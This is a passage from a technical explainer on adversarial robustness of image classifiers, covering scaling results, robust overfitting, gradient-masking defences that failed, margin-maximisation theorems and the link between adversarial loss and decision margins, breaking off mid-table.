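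Here $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of training images, and $E$ is the loss that would remain if both were infinite. $B$ and $E$ depend on how realistic the generated images are. With one of the better generators, $E$ was 0.56, and by extrapolation it would be 0.48 with perfect images. (The loss in question is TRADES, a common variant of adversarial training that adds the clean loss to a penalty on the difference between the network's outputs for clean and perturbed images.)

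According to the fit, the network and the dataset should grow at about the same rate when the images are high quality. With a hundred times more computation, the network should be about nine times larger and the dataset about eleven times larger. By this standard, the 2023 record holder was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same computation to train a network with 79 million weights instead of 267 million, on more images, and got 71.59%. Their best network was trained on 500 million images, counting repeats.

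*The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* also reports that scale helps, but in its experiments a tenfold increase in model size reduced the attack success rate by 13.4% on average, while a tenfold increase in data reduced it by only 3.2%. The attacks had no access to the models' gradients, so these numbers aren't comparable to AutoAttack results.

The formula also predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited perfect data. Reaching that level would take around $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end AI chips. The paper's best run used a little over $10^{21}$, so the prediction extrapolates across nine orders of magnitude and could easily be far off.

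A test with people gives some independent support for a limit, though. Bartoldson and colleagues had three people classify the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network got wrong. If those people would have classified all the other attacked images correctly, their average accuracy on the full test set would be 90.46%. The researchers judged 727 of the perturbed images invalid, meaning that the original label no longer fitted, because the images had become ambiguous or clearly showed an object of a different class.

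The study was small, and all three people belonged to the research team. But if their judgement is right, a margin above 8/255 would be a mistake for about 7% of CIFAR-10 test images, because the network would have to keep the original label on a picture that no longer shows the object. Removing those images from the test raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49%.

### ImageNet and the loss of clean accuracy

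On ImageNet, at a budget of 4/255, the best result Bunzel lists is 78.80% clean and 62.12% robust accuracy, from Swin-L, a large transformer, with MeanSparse added. Almost all the robust ImageNet networks on the leaderboard were trained only on ImageNet's own training set, about 1.28 million photographs. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) says Swin-L and two other robust networks were trained for 300 epochs with strong augmentation. It isn't clear how much MeanSparse contributes to Swin-L's result. In its designers' first tests, it improved the ImageNet record by less than 0.1 points, compared with one point on CIFAR-10.

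These were still the leading results in mid-2026, when the newest network on RobustBench dated from 2024. Progress may have stalled, or fewer people may just be submitting results. Testing large networks is slow. In *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) needed 5.4 hours on a high-end chip to run AutoAttack on 1,000 images with the same Swin-L model.

Robust networks also make more mistakes on ordinary images. Bunzel compared their clean accuracy with that of exactly the same architectures without adversarial training, where published figures were available. The robust versions were 7.9 points lower on CIFAR-10 at the $\ell_\infty$ budget, 8.5 points lower on ImageNet, and 14 points lower on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes and the same number of images as CIFAR-10. The best CIFAR-10 networks have narrowed this gap, but the current record holder is still 5.9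 points below the best ordinary classifier.

### Robust overfitting

With a small dataset, training for longer can make a network less robust. In *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) lowered the learning rate after epochs 100 and 150 of a standard 200-epoch run. Robust accuracy on test images jumped just after the first reduction, peaked within a few epochs, and then declined for most of the remaining training, even though the adversarial loss on the training images kept falling. Clean test accuracy also kept improving, so monitoring it would not have revealed the decline.

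Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, measured a drop in PGD accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 52.8% at its peak to 44.4% at the end of training. Early stopping avoids most of this loss by keeping the weights from the epoch with the highest PGD accuracy on held-out images. Rice and colleagues found that plain PGD training with early stopping matched nearly all the newer algorithms of the time, so some of the apparent progress up to 2020 had come from stopping at a better time.

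Robust accuracy is the share of images whose margins exceed the attack budget, so a drop from 52.8% to 44.4% means that at least 8% of the test images had margins above the budget at the peak and below it at the end. Over the same epochs, robust accuracy on the training images rose. Margins can therefore grow on training points while shrinking on many test points, so a method that enlarges training margins still needs evidence that it enlarges test margins too.

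Jin, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *S2O*, discuss theoretical bounds on this gap. For perturbations in the $\ell_2$ norm, these have the form

$$\text{test robust error} \;\le\; \text{training robust error at logit margin } \gamma \;+\; \Omega.$$

The first term on the right is the share of training points whose logit margin the attacker can push down to $\gamma$ or lower. In the version that Jin and colleagues build on, $\Omega$ shrinks as $\gamma$ or the number of training points increases, and grows with the size of the weights. Scaling up the scores doesn't help, because the weight term grows with them. Bounds like this are usually too loose to predict a deep network's accuracy, but they show why large margins on the training set aren't enough if the network needed very large weights to get them.

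One of several explanations for robust overfitting is that robust classification needs more data. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, analysed two classes drawn from Gaussian distributions in $d$ dimensions. In this setting, a single example can be enough to learn an accurate classifier, but the number needed for a robust one grows roughly with $\sqrt{d}$. This is consistent with the gains from extra images, but it doesn't explain why robustness rises and then falls.

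Wu and colleagues instead blame how steeply the adversarial loss rises when the final weights change slightly. They trained networks to keep the loss low even under a worst-case change to the weights, and the final PGD accuracy rose from 44.4% to 54.7%, close to its peak of 55.4%. This is strong evidence that the method works but weaker evidence about the cause, because anything that makes the training set harder to fit might have a similar effect.

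A third possibility is that the labels are partly wrong. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021) argue in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* that a perturbed image inherits the original's label even if the perturbation has made that label less appropriate, and that the network starts to memorise these mismatches late in training. The invalid test images that Bartoldson and colleagues found make this explanation more plausible, and their preliminary results suggest that attacks during training also produce such images. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* offers another explanation, in which the network first learns features that several classes share and later drops them for features specific to one class.

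Whichever explanation is right, more data helps. According to *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025), adversarial training methods add synthetic images because CIFAR-10's limited data leads to overfitting. A network that trains on each image only about once has little opportunity to memorise it. Changing the attack may also help. BETA, a method that gives the attacker a different objective, showed no robust overfitting in the reported experiments.

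### Hidden gradients and the defences that failed

Many other defences once had higher reported robust accuracies than adversarial training. Most failed because they only made the attacker's gradients useless, a problem known as gradient masking.

Suppose a defence rounds every colour value to the nearest tenth before passing the image to the network. A value of 0.34 becomes 0.3, and a tiny change to the original value doesn't alter the result, so the gradient is zero and PGD fails. The measured robust accuracy is misleadingly high, because the adversarial examples are still there. Raising the value by 0.02, which is within a budget of 8/255, changes the rounded value to 0.4. Some margins may even have shrunk, because rounding can turn a small change into a larger one. An attacker can get around the defence by ignoring the rounding step when computing the gradient.

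Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) used tricks of this kind in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. Seven of nine defences from a leading machine learning conference that year relied on hidden gradients, and the attacks broke six of these completely and one partially. The other two used adversarial training. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) describes AutoAttack as a response to this problem. AutoAttack exposed many more cases. When Croce and Hein retested 49 deterministic defences with it, eight lost more than 30 percentage points, according to *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026).

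Faulty evaluations still get through peer review. Carlini (2024), in *yet another broken defense*, describes a major security conference paper that reported over 60% accuracy on MNIST at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.5. That is impossible, because such a budget lets the attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey, after which no classifier can do much better than guessing. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) points out that in the evaluation of a defence called SABRE, PGD with 100 steps did less damage than a single FGSM step. More steps should make an attack stronger, so this result suggests the attack isn't working properly.

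Adversarial training has held up better largely because it adds nothing at test time for an attacker to get around. It produces an ordinary network whose measured accuracy drops only a little under stronger attacks. For networks like those of Bartoldson and colleagues, robust accuracy is about one point higher under 40-step PGD than under AutoAttack. Adversarial training can still produce hidden gradients if the attack used in training is too weak, as happens when training with FGSM collapses.

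AutoAttack can also miss hidden gradients. One recent defence did well against it, but an attack designed specifically for that defence cut its CIFAR-10 robust accuracy to 11%. RobustBench therefore accepts results from tailored attacks and aims to show the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found for each network.

### Attacks outside the training budget

All of these accuracies apply to one norm and one budget. Mądry and colleagues tested their networks at other $\ell_\infty$ budgets and found equal or better accuracy below the training budget. On MNIST, accuracy dropped sharply soon after the budget exceeded 0.3, the value used in training. Robustness also varies with the norm. *Auto-ART* reports an average gap of 23.5 percentage points across ten networks when it considers the worst case over several norms.

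Many harmless-looking changes don't fit inside any of the usual balls. Moving a photograph one pixel to the side can change the values along a sharp edge by almost the full range from 0 to 1, far more than 8/255, though a person would hardly notice. Fog, blur and camera noise can also exceed the budget, and adversarial training doesn't search for the worst version of them. RobustBench tests robustness to these common corruptions separately, using CIFAR-10-C, an altered copy of the test set.

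## When does adversarial training provably maximise a margin?

For a linear classifier, the highest loss within the budget has an exact formula that includes the point's margin. One can use this formula to prove that training for long enough against $\ell_2$ attacks moves the boundary as far as possible from the closest training points. Similar theorems exist for some deep networks, but their "margin" is a score divided by the size of the weights, not a distance between inputs.

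### The worst case for a linear classifier

A linear classifier for two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, predicts the sign of $w \cdot x$. Its logit margin is $\phi(x) = y\, w \cdot x$, and a perturbation $\delta$ changes this margin by $y\, w \cdot \delta$. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget of $\epsilon$, the worst perturbation is the FGSM step, which lowers the logit margin by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. With an $\ell_2$ budget of $\epsilon$, the largest drop is $\epsilon$ times the length of $w$. In both cases, the factor multiplying $\epsilon$ is the dual norm of the weights, written $\|w\|_*$.

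The margin $R(x)$ is the logit margin divided by the same dual norm, so

$$\min_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \phi(x + \delta) = \phi(x) - \epsilon \|w\|_* = \|w\|_* \, (R(x) - \epsilon).$$

For instance, a point with an $\ell_2$ margin of 0.8 and weights of length 5 has a logit margin of 4. At a budget of 0.3, an attacker can reduce this to $5 \times 0.5 = 2.5$. (For misclassified points the formula still works if $R$ counts as negative.)

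Most of the theory uses the exponential loss $e^{-\phi}$, which is almost equal to cross-entropy when the loss is small. The adversarial loss is then $e^{-\|w\|_*(R - \epsilon)}$. If the weight norm stays fixed, this loss falls exactly when the point's margin $R$ grows, whether the point is vulnerable or safe.

But the weight norm usually changes during training, and rescaling the weights changes the loss without moving the boundary.

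### Why long training favours the smallest margin

With the exponential loss, each point affects the gradient in proportion to its current loss. For two points with margins 1 and 2, the ratio of these gradient weights is

$$\frac{e^{-\|w\|_*(1 - \epsilon)}}{e^{-\|w\|_*(2 - \epsilon)}} = e^{\|w\|_*}.$$

The budget cancels out. The closer point counts about 2.7 times as much as the other at a weight norm of 1, and about 22,000 times as much at a norm of 10.

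If some boundary gives every training point a margin above the budget, the loss can approach zero, but only if the weights grow without limit. The closest points therefore come to determine nearly the whole update. Writing $\mathcal{L}$ for the sum of the adversarial losses over $n$ points,

$$\min_i R(x_i) - \epsilon - \frac{\log n}{\|w\|_*} \;\le\; \frac{\log(1/\mathcal{L})}{\|w\|_*} \;\le\; \min_i R(x_i) - \epsilon.$$

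At a large weight norm, a low loss thus requires the smallest margin to be large, but the norm may have to be very large. With 50,000 training points, $\log n$ is about 10.8, so the two bounds come within 0.01 of each other only when the norm is above 1,000.

### The theorem for separable data

Li, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, assumed data that a hyperplane through the origin can separate, the exponential loss, a small constant step size and an exact inner maximum. Let $\gamma$ be the largest possible value of the smallest training margin. They proved that if the $\ell_2$ budget is below $\gamma$, the direction of the weights converges to that of the maximum-margin hyperplane, which a support vector machine also finds.

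If the budget is above $\gamma$, no hyperplane can protect every training point. The adversarial loss then has a single minimum at finite weights, and minimising it is equivalent to ordinary training with a penalty on the weight norm. Points farther from the boundary still have some influence on the solution, so it need not maximise the smallest margin.

Ordinary training on clean data also converges to the maximum-margin hyperplane, as Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 (recounted in Vardi's 2022 survey, *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*). This is an example of implicit bias, an algorithm's tendency to find particular solutions among the many that fit the data. For linear classifiers and $\ell_2$ attacks, adversarial training therefore converges to the same boundary as ordinary training, but it can do so much faster. After $T$ updates, the error in direction shrinks like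 $1/\log T$ in ordinary training, so halving it requires squaring the number of updates. In adversarial training, the error can shrink like $1/\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors, so halving it takes about four times as many updates.

The speed-up comes from larger weights. Li and colleagues showed that the part of the weight vector perpendicular to the maximum-margin direction stays bounded, so the vector aligns more closely with that direction as it grows. Its length after $t$ updates grows roughly like $\log t / (\gamma - \epsilon)$, because the attack reduces each margin and the weights must grow more to compensate. When the budget $\epsilon$ is 95% of $\gamma$, the vector is about twenty times as long as it would be without an attack.

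The $1/\sqrt{T}$ rate also requires setting the budget about $1/\sqrt{T}$ below $\gamma$, where $T$ is the planned number of updates, so one would need to know $\gamma$ in advance. With a fixed budget, the same argument gives only a logarithmic rate, although with a better constant.

Li and colleagues tested the theorem on four points in the plane, for which the maximum-margin boundary is the horizontal axis. With a budget of 0.95, adversarial training approached that boundary much faster than ordinary training did. Starting from zero weights, the first update is the same in both cases, since the attacker has nothing to exploit yet. The $\ell_2$ margins after that update and in the limit follow from the coordinates:

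| Point | Class | Margin after first update | Margin in the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.5, 1) | +1 | 0.54 | 1 |
| (−0.5, −1) | −1 | 1.11 | 1 |
| (−0.75, −1) | −1 | 1.25 | 1 |
| (2, 1) | +1 | 1.96 | 1 |

The smallest margin nearly doubles, but the other three shrink, and the average margin falls from 1.21 to 1. So training can reduce most of the margins even where the theorem holds exactly.

The result also depends on the small gradient steps. According to *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training*, training may never converge if the attacker and a linear classifier take turns making their best response to each other.

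### Other norms and other optimisers

With an $\ell_\infty$ budget, gradient descent converges to a compromise between two norms. The limit maximises the smallest value of

$$y_i\, w \cdot x_i - \epsilon \|w\|_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|w\|_2 = 1.$$

The attack contributes the $\ell_1$ norm, and gradient descent contributes the $\ell_2$ norm. Li and colleagues showed that every training point ends up with an $\ell_\infty$ margin of at least $\epsilon$, but the smallest of these margins is not necessarily as large as possible. The boundary approaches the one that maximises the smallest $\ell_\infty$ margin only as $\epsilon$ approaches that maximum. The proven convergence rate is again logarithmic.

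The compromise depends on the optimiser. *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues, 2024) extended the theorem to steepest descent, a family of methods that measure the size of an update in different norms. Coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time, favours a small $\ell_1$ norm, so it does maximise the smallest $\ell_\infty$ margin. On some synthetic data, coordinate descent and gradient descent generalised about equally well after ordinary training, but after adversarial training on few points, the gaps between their training and test robust accuracies differed by more than 20 percentage points.

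The optimiser also mattered for small ReLU networks that distinguished handwritten 2s from 7s at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.2. Gradient descent and sign descent, which uses only the sign of each gradient entry, both reached 100% robust accuracy on the training images, so every training margin was above the budget. But sign descent was 4.11 points better on the test images, averaged over three runs, and avoided robust overfitting.

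### Deep networks and the normalised margin

A deep network has no comparable formula for the worst score in the ball. Most theorems instead cover homogeneous networks, where multiplying all the weights by a positive number $c$ multiplies the output by $c^k$ for some fixed $k$. A ReLU network with $k$ layers has this property if it has no bias terms and no skip connections, which carry a layer's input past that layer. Scaling the weights changes the scores but not the boundary, so Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, divided out the scale. Their normalised margin is

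$$\rho(\theta) = \min_i \frac{y_i f(x_i; \theta)}{\|\theta\|_2^k},$$

where $f$ is the network's output and $\theta$ contains all its weights.

Lyu and Li studied ordinary training with gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. They proved that once the loss is low enough to guarantee that every training point is classified correctly, a smoothed version of the normalised margin never decreases. For the exponential loss, this smoothed margin is $\log(1/\mathcal{L}) / \|\theta\|_2^k$, where $\mathcal{L}$ is now the sum of the clean losses.

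Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues (2024), in *Flavors of Margin*, give a short proof. The logarithm of the smoothed margin is $\log\log(1/\mathcal{L}) - k\log\|\theta\|_2$. Let $g$ be the length of the loss gradient. The loss falls at rate $g^2$, so the first term rises at rate $g^2 / (\mathcal{L}\log(1/\mathcal{L}))$. The weights move at speed $g$, so $k\log\|\theta\|_2$ rises at a rate of at most $kg/\|\theta\|_2$. To compare the two rates, write $q_i$ for the score $y_i f(x_i;\theta)$. Homogeneity gives

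$$\|\theta\|_2\, g \;\ge\; \theta \cdot (-\nabla \mathcal{L}) \;=\; k\sum_i e^{-q_i} q_i \;\ge\; k\, \mathcal{L}\log(1/\mathcal{L}).$$

The last step holds because no single loss exceeds the sum, so every $q_i$ is at least $\log(1/\mathcal{L})$. The first term therefore rises at a rate of at least $kg/\|\theta\|_2$, and the smoothed margin cannot fall.

A quantity that never falls can still level off at a low value. Lyu and Li therefore also studied the limit. The weights approach the direction of a Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) point of the problem

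$$\min_\theta \tfrac{1}{2}\|\theta\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i f(x_i; \theta) \ge 1 \text{ for all } i,$$

which asks for the smallest weights that give every training point a score of at least 1. A KKT point satisfies the first-order conditions for an optimum, much as a flat point does in ordinary calculus. Vardi points out that it may not even be a local optimum.

Lyu and Zhu, in *Implicit Bias of Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, extended the result to adversarial training. The constraint then requires every training point to have a score of at least 1 after the attack. The proof requires that the adversarial loss go to zero and that the attack's perturbation stay the same when all the weights grow by a common factor. *Transformed Low-Rank Parameterization Can Help Robust Generalization for Tensor Neural Networks* (2023) notes that FGSM and PGD meet the second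 condition. Both use the gradient's direction or signs, which such scaling doesn't change.

### A large normalised margin can go with a short distance

The normalised margin is measured relative to the size of the weights, whereas an attacker cares about the distance between inputs. Lyu and Li note that dividing the normalised margin by a suitable Lipschitz constant gives a lower bound on the $\ell_2$ distance from each training point to the boundary. This bound can increase without the distance increasing.

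A small example shows how the two can differ. Suppose the training set consists of the point $(2, 1)$ in one class and its mirror image $(-2, -1)$ in the other. A linear classifier trained directly converges to the boundary $2x_1 + x_2 = 0$, which is 2.24 from each point in $\ell_2$ distance. Now write the same kind of classifier with squared weights,

$$f(x) = u_1^2 x_1 + u_2^2 x_2,$$

which is homogeneous with $k = 2$. The smallest weights that give both points a score of 1 have $u_2 = 0$. From a start where both weights are non-zero, training converges to the boundary $x_1 = 0$, at a distance of only 2. It has maximised the normalised margin, but the linear classifier achieved a larger distance.

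If $u_1$ starts at zero, its gradient is also zero, so it never changes. Training then ends at the boundary $x_2 = 0$, at a distance of 1. This solution is also a KKT point, even though any increase in $u_1$ would raise the normalised margin. Adversarial training with an $\ell_2$ budget below 1 gives the same three boundaries. Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues analysed a general version of the squared-weight classifier and found that gradient descent favours a small $\ell_1$ norm of the resulting linear weights.

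The difference can be much greater in nonlinear networks. *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (Min and Vidal, 2024) considers two classes made up of $K$ tight clusters whose centres have length 1 and lie at right angles to one another. Its analysis and experiments suggest that ordinary training of a two-layer ReLU network finds only the average direction of each class. An input then reaches the boundary if it moves by $1/K$ along each of the $K$ cluster directions, which is a distance of $1/\sqrt{K}$, or 0.1 for 100 clusters. Another classifier could resist perturbations of nearly 0.71. Frei and colleagues had earlier proved a similar failure for ReLU networks trained by gradient flow. These results are for training without attacks, so they don't show that adversarial training would miss the better boundary.

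Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues proved the margin result for every form of steepest descent, with the corresponding norm in place of $\|\theta\|_2$. Two optimisers with different norms can therefore increase different normalised margins of the same network. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) extends this kind of result to Adam and Muon, which people use in practice.

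### Conditions that real networks break

| The theorems assume | Usual practice |
|---|---|
| A homogeneous network | Residual networks with skip connections and bias terms |
| Adversarial loss that goes to zero on the training set | Early stopping, or too many images for the network to fit them all |
| Endless training, with weights that grow without limit | A limited number of epochs, often with a penalty on large weights |
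| Infinitely small steps, in most of the deep-network results | Larger steps on random batches of images |

The first condition may turn out to be the least serious, because *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2025) proves margin and KKT results for a class of networks that are only close to homogeneous. However, these results are for ordinary training rather than adversarial training.

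The zero-loss condition is harder to satisfy. The best CIFAR-10 networks train on hundreds of millions of generated images, so they are unlikely to have fitted the whole ball around every training image. The linear case suggests that when the condition fails, the loss has a minimum at finite weights and distant points still influence where the boundary ends up.

Even networks that meet the conditions may need impractically long training. Lyu and Li trained convolutional networks on MNIST for 10,000 epochs. With a constant learning rate, the normalised margin reached about 0.00018 and was still rising slowly at the end. Raising the learning rate as the loss fell brought the margin to about 0.0012, but by then the loss was below $10^{-800}$, too small for ordinary floating-point arithmetic. Longer training did noticeably increase the $\ell_2$ distances to the boundary on both training and test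 images. This is encouraging evidence for a link between the normalised margin and these distances, which the theorem doesn't establish.

Finally, the attack used in training limits what the theorem guarantees. Lyu and Zhu's result covers both FGSM and PGD, but for FGSM the constraint applies only to the perturbed inputs that FGSM finds. A network can classify all of those correctly and still have very small margins, as happens in catastrophic overfitting.

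### More robust on the training set, less robust on new data

All these theorems concern training points. *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang, 2022) proves that adversarial training can find the solution the linear theorem predicts and still increase robust error on new data.

In an example from Clarysse and colleagues, the first coordinate of each input is $+r/2$ for one class and $-r/2$ for the other. The remaining $d - 1$ coordinates are Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The attacker may shift only the first coordinate, by up to $\epsilon < r/2$. They call this a directed attack because it uses the whole perturbation to remove information about the class. A classifier that uses only the first coordinate would be perfectly accurate and robust.

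With fewer than $d - 1$ training points, the noise alone can also separate the training set. Let $m$ be the largest margin it can achieve there. The classifier puts a weight $s$ on the first coordinate and a weight $b$ on the best noise direction, with $s^2 + b^2 = 1$. Its smallest training score under attack is

$$s\left(\frac{r}{2} - \epsilon\right) + b\,m,$$

and this is largest when $s/b = (r/2 - \epsilon)/m$. A larger training budget makes the first coordinate less useful, so the classifier relies more on noise. On new data the noise has nothing to do with the class, and the robust error is

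$$\Phi\left(-\frac{(r/2 - \epsilon_{\text{train}})(r/2 - \epsilon_{\text{test}})}{\sigma m}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. This increases with the training budget.

For example, with $r = 12$, $d = 1{,}000$, $\sigma = 1$ and 50 training points, $m$ is about 4.5. At a test budget of 4, the robust error is about 0.4% after ordinary training and about 19% after adversarial training at the same budget. Yet adversarial training increases the smallest training margin, measured along the only coordinate the attacker can change, from about 9.3 to 16. The boundary is farther away in that direction because the classifier gives that coordinate less weight.

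The finding of Clarysse and colleagues is consistent with the theorem of Li and colleagues. It relies on the same kind of limit, and adversarial training maximises the smallest attacked score on the 50 training points, but the theorem does not bound the error on new points. With an ordinary $\ell_2$ attack, the same linear classifier would converge to the same boundary as in ordinary training. The harmful effect also occurs with small $\ell_1$ budgets, where the attacker's best choice is to put the whole budget on the first coordinate.

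In the version they published in 2023, Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang tested adversarial training on photographs of water birds and land birds, using attacks that changed the lighting on the bird or blurred it. With 20 training images, robust error rose with the training budget, because the networks made more mistakes on clean images and gained only a little resistance to the attack. Early stopping did not solve the problem. Adversarial training did help when there were more images, and 50 were enough in the motion-blur experiment. It improved robustness to the usual $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ attacks even with few images.

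## Why can a point's margin shrink while its adversarial loss falls?

For a linear classifier with a fixed weight norm, a point's adversarial loss falls exactly when its margin grows. In a deep network, the loss can fall while the margin shrinks, even with a single training point and an attacker who always finds the worst perturbation. The adversarial loss depends on the worst input within the perturbation budget, which usually isn't on the decision boundary, so an update can lower the loss at that input and still move the boundary closer to the point.

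The reason is easiest to see when the loss is the negative of the logit margin. This logit loss, $L(\delta) = -\phi(x + \delta)$, is negative where the classifier is right and zero on the decision boundary.

### An example on a line

Suppose the attacker can move an image in only one useful direction, and a move of length $t$ (in units of 1/255) gives a logit loss of $t - 4$. The loss reaches zero at $t = 4$, so the margin is 4. With a budget of 8, the worst perturbation has length 8 and the adversarial loss is 4.

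If an update changes the loss to $0.5t - 1$, the adversarial loss at $t = 8$ falls to 3. But the loss now reaches zero at $t = 2$, so the margin has halved.

A point that is already safe can also lose margin. With a budget of 2, the original classifier's adversarial loss is −2. Changing the classifier to $2t - 7$ lowers the loss to −3 but moves the boundary from 4 to 3.5.

On a straight line with slope $a$ and margin $R$, the adversarial loss at budget $\epsilon$ is $a(\epsilon - R)$. For a vulnerable point, $\epsilon - R$ is positive, so an update can lower the loss by flattening the slope instead of enlarging the margin. In the example with a budget of 8, halving the slope alone would have cut the loss from 4 to 2, so the loss could fall to 3 even though the margin shrank. For a safe point, $\epsilon - R$ is negative, so a steeper slope lowers the loss.

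### The theorem and its proof

Ding and colleagues worked out which distance does grow when the adversarial loss falls. Let $\rho$ be the adversarial loss before the update, and let

$$r_\theta(\rho) = \min \{\|\delta\| : L_\theta(\delta) \ge \rho\}$$

be the length of the shortest perturbation that raises the logit loss to $\rho$. The margin is $r_\theta(0)$. If an update from weights $\theta_0$ to $\theta_1$ lowers the adversarial loss at budget $\epsilon$, then $r_\theta(\rho)$ grows. How this distance relates to the margin depends on the budget:

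- If $\epsilon$ equals the margin before the update, the distance is the margin, so the margin grows.
- If $\epsilon$ is smaller than the margin, the distance is a lower bound on the margin.
- If $\epsilon$ is larger than the margin, the distance is an upper bound on the margin.

The proof takes four steps.

1. Before the update, $\rho$ is the highest loss in the ball of radius $\epsilon$. Some perturbation of length at most $\epsilon$ reaches it, so $r_{\theta_0}(\rho) \le \epsilon$.
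2. After the update, the highest loss in the ball is below $\rho$. Any perturbation that reaches $\rho$ must now be longer than $\epsilon$, so $r_{\theta_1}(\rho) > \epsilon$, and the distance has grown.
3. The loss varies continuously and first reaches zero at the margin. Hence $\rho$ is zero if the budget equals the margin, negative if the budget is smaller, and zero or more if it is larger.
4. If $\rho$ is negative, every perturbation that raises the loss to zero also raises it to $\rho$, so the boundary is at least as far away as the distance $r_\theta(\rho)$. If $\rho$ is positive, every perturbation that raises the loss to $\rho$ has also raised it to zero, so the boundary is at most that far away. Both statements hold before and after the update.

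The table applies this to the example and adds an update for a budget equal to the margin.

| Budget | Logit loss after the update | Adversarial loss | Distance $r_\theta(\rho)$ | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $2t - 7$ | −2 → −3 | 2 → 2.5 (lower bound) | 4 → 3.5 |
| 4 | $0.5t - 3$ | 0 → −1 | 4 → 6 (the margin) | 4 → 6 |
| 8 | $0.5t - 1$ | 4 → 3 | 8 → 10 (upper bound) | 4 → 2 |

A growing lower bound is useful even when the margin shrinks. If a point is already safe at the budget, its loss stays negative throughout the ball, so its margin stays above the budget.

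The upper bound gives no such protection. An update that made the logit loss equal to 3 everywhere would also lower the adversarial loss at a budget of 8 from 4 to 3, but the classifier would then misclassify even the clean image. If the update brings the adversarial loss below zero, however, every point in the ball is classified correctly and the margin must have grown past the budget. A vulnerable point's margin can therefore shrink only if the attack still succeeds after the update.

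### Whether a gradient step would do this

The updates in the table are hand-picked, and gradient descent might not make them. The original loss has the form $at - b$, with $a = 1$ and $b = 4$. A gradient step on the loss at $t = 8$ lowers $a$ and raises $b$, so the margin, $b/a$, grows. A step large enough to cut the adversarial loss from 4 to 3 increases the margin from 4 to about 4.6.

But we can also write the same loss as $a(t - 6) + b$, with $a = 1$ and $b = 2$. A gradient step at $t = 8$ with a learning rate of 0.2 changes it to $0.6(t - 6) + 1.8$. The adversarial loss again falls from 4 to 3, but the margin also falls from 4 to 3. Lowering $a$ now tilts the line around $t = 6$, which raises the loss at distances below 6, including the old boundary at $t = 4$.

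These two classifiers give identical scores before the step, and the attacker finds the same perturbation for both. They differ only in how the weights produce the scores. For a deep network, one therefore has to measure whether margins grow or shrink. Xu and colleagues did this for two training steps and found that 28.8% and 29.4% of the margins below 8/255 were shrinking. Each step used a whole batch, so other images may have caused some of the shrinkage.

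### From the logit loss to cross-entropy

Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, depends on all the scores and not just the top two contenders. Ding and colleagues connect it to the theorem through a smooth version of the logit loss, the soft logit margin loss:

$$S(x) = \log \sum_{j \neq y} e^{z^j(x)} - z^y(x).$$

It is never below the logit loss and exceeds it by at most $\log(K - 1)$, which is about 2.2 for ten classes.

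Cross-entropy equals $\log(1 + e^{S})$, so it increases with $S$. The worst perturbation of a point is therefore the same for cross-entropy and $S$, and an update that lowers the point's adversarial loss under one also lowers it under the other. The proof above also works with $S$ in place of the logit loss, but the distance to $S = 0$ is not exactly the margin.

$S$ is zero where the network gives the true class a probability of exactly one half, which corresponds to a cross-entropy of 0.69. Ding and colleagues call the distance to the nearest such input the SLM-margin. It is never larger than the distance to the decision boundary, because a class with more than half the probability always has the top score. If the budget is no larger than the SLM-margin, so that the network already gives the true class at least half the probability everywhere in the ball, a step that lowers the adversarial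 cross-entropy increases a lower bound on the true margin.

The upper bound has a corresponding threshold, which is a cross-entropy of 2.30 for ten classes. At or above this level, the true class has at most a tenth of the probability, so some other class scores at least as high. If the adversarial loss starts above the threshold, the distance that grows is an upper bound on the margin.

When the loss is between 0.69 and 2.30, the theorem guarantees neither bound. A true class with a probability of 0.3 is predicted if the other nine classes share the rest evenly, but not if one of them has a probability of 0.6. So points with the same loss can lie on either side of the decision boundary.

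### Collapse at large budgets

Early in training, nearly every margin is small, so a large fixed perturbation budget exceeds almost all of them. Lowering a point's loss then guarantees only a larger upper bound on its margin. Ding and colleagues therefore expected training to work better if the budget started small and grew.

They trained Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 against ten-step PGD at eight $\ell_\infty$ budgets, from 4/255 to 32/255. For each budget, they trained one network with the budget fixed and another with it growing linearly from zero over the first 50 epochs, roughly a third of the run. An image counted as robust only if it withstood all 320 PGD attacks, most of which were created against other networks. The table gives accuracies for six of the budgets, with robust accuracy always measured at 8/255.

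| Training budget | Fixed: clean | Fixed: robust | Growing: clean | Growing: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 85.14% | 46.47% | 85.63% | 46.19% |
| 16/255 | 68.86% | 46.09% | 70.68% | 47.00% |
| 20/255 | 61.06% | 43.13% | 65.81% | 44.39% |
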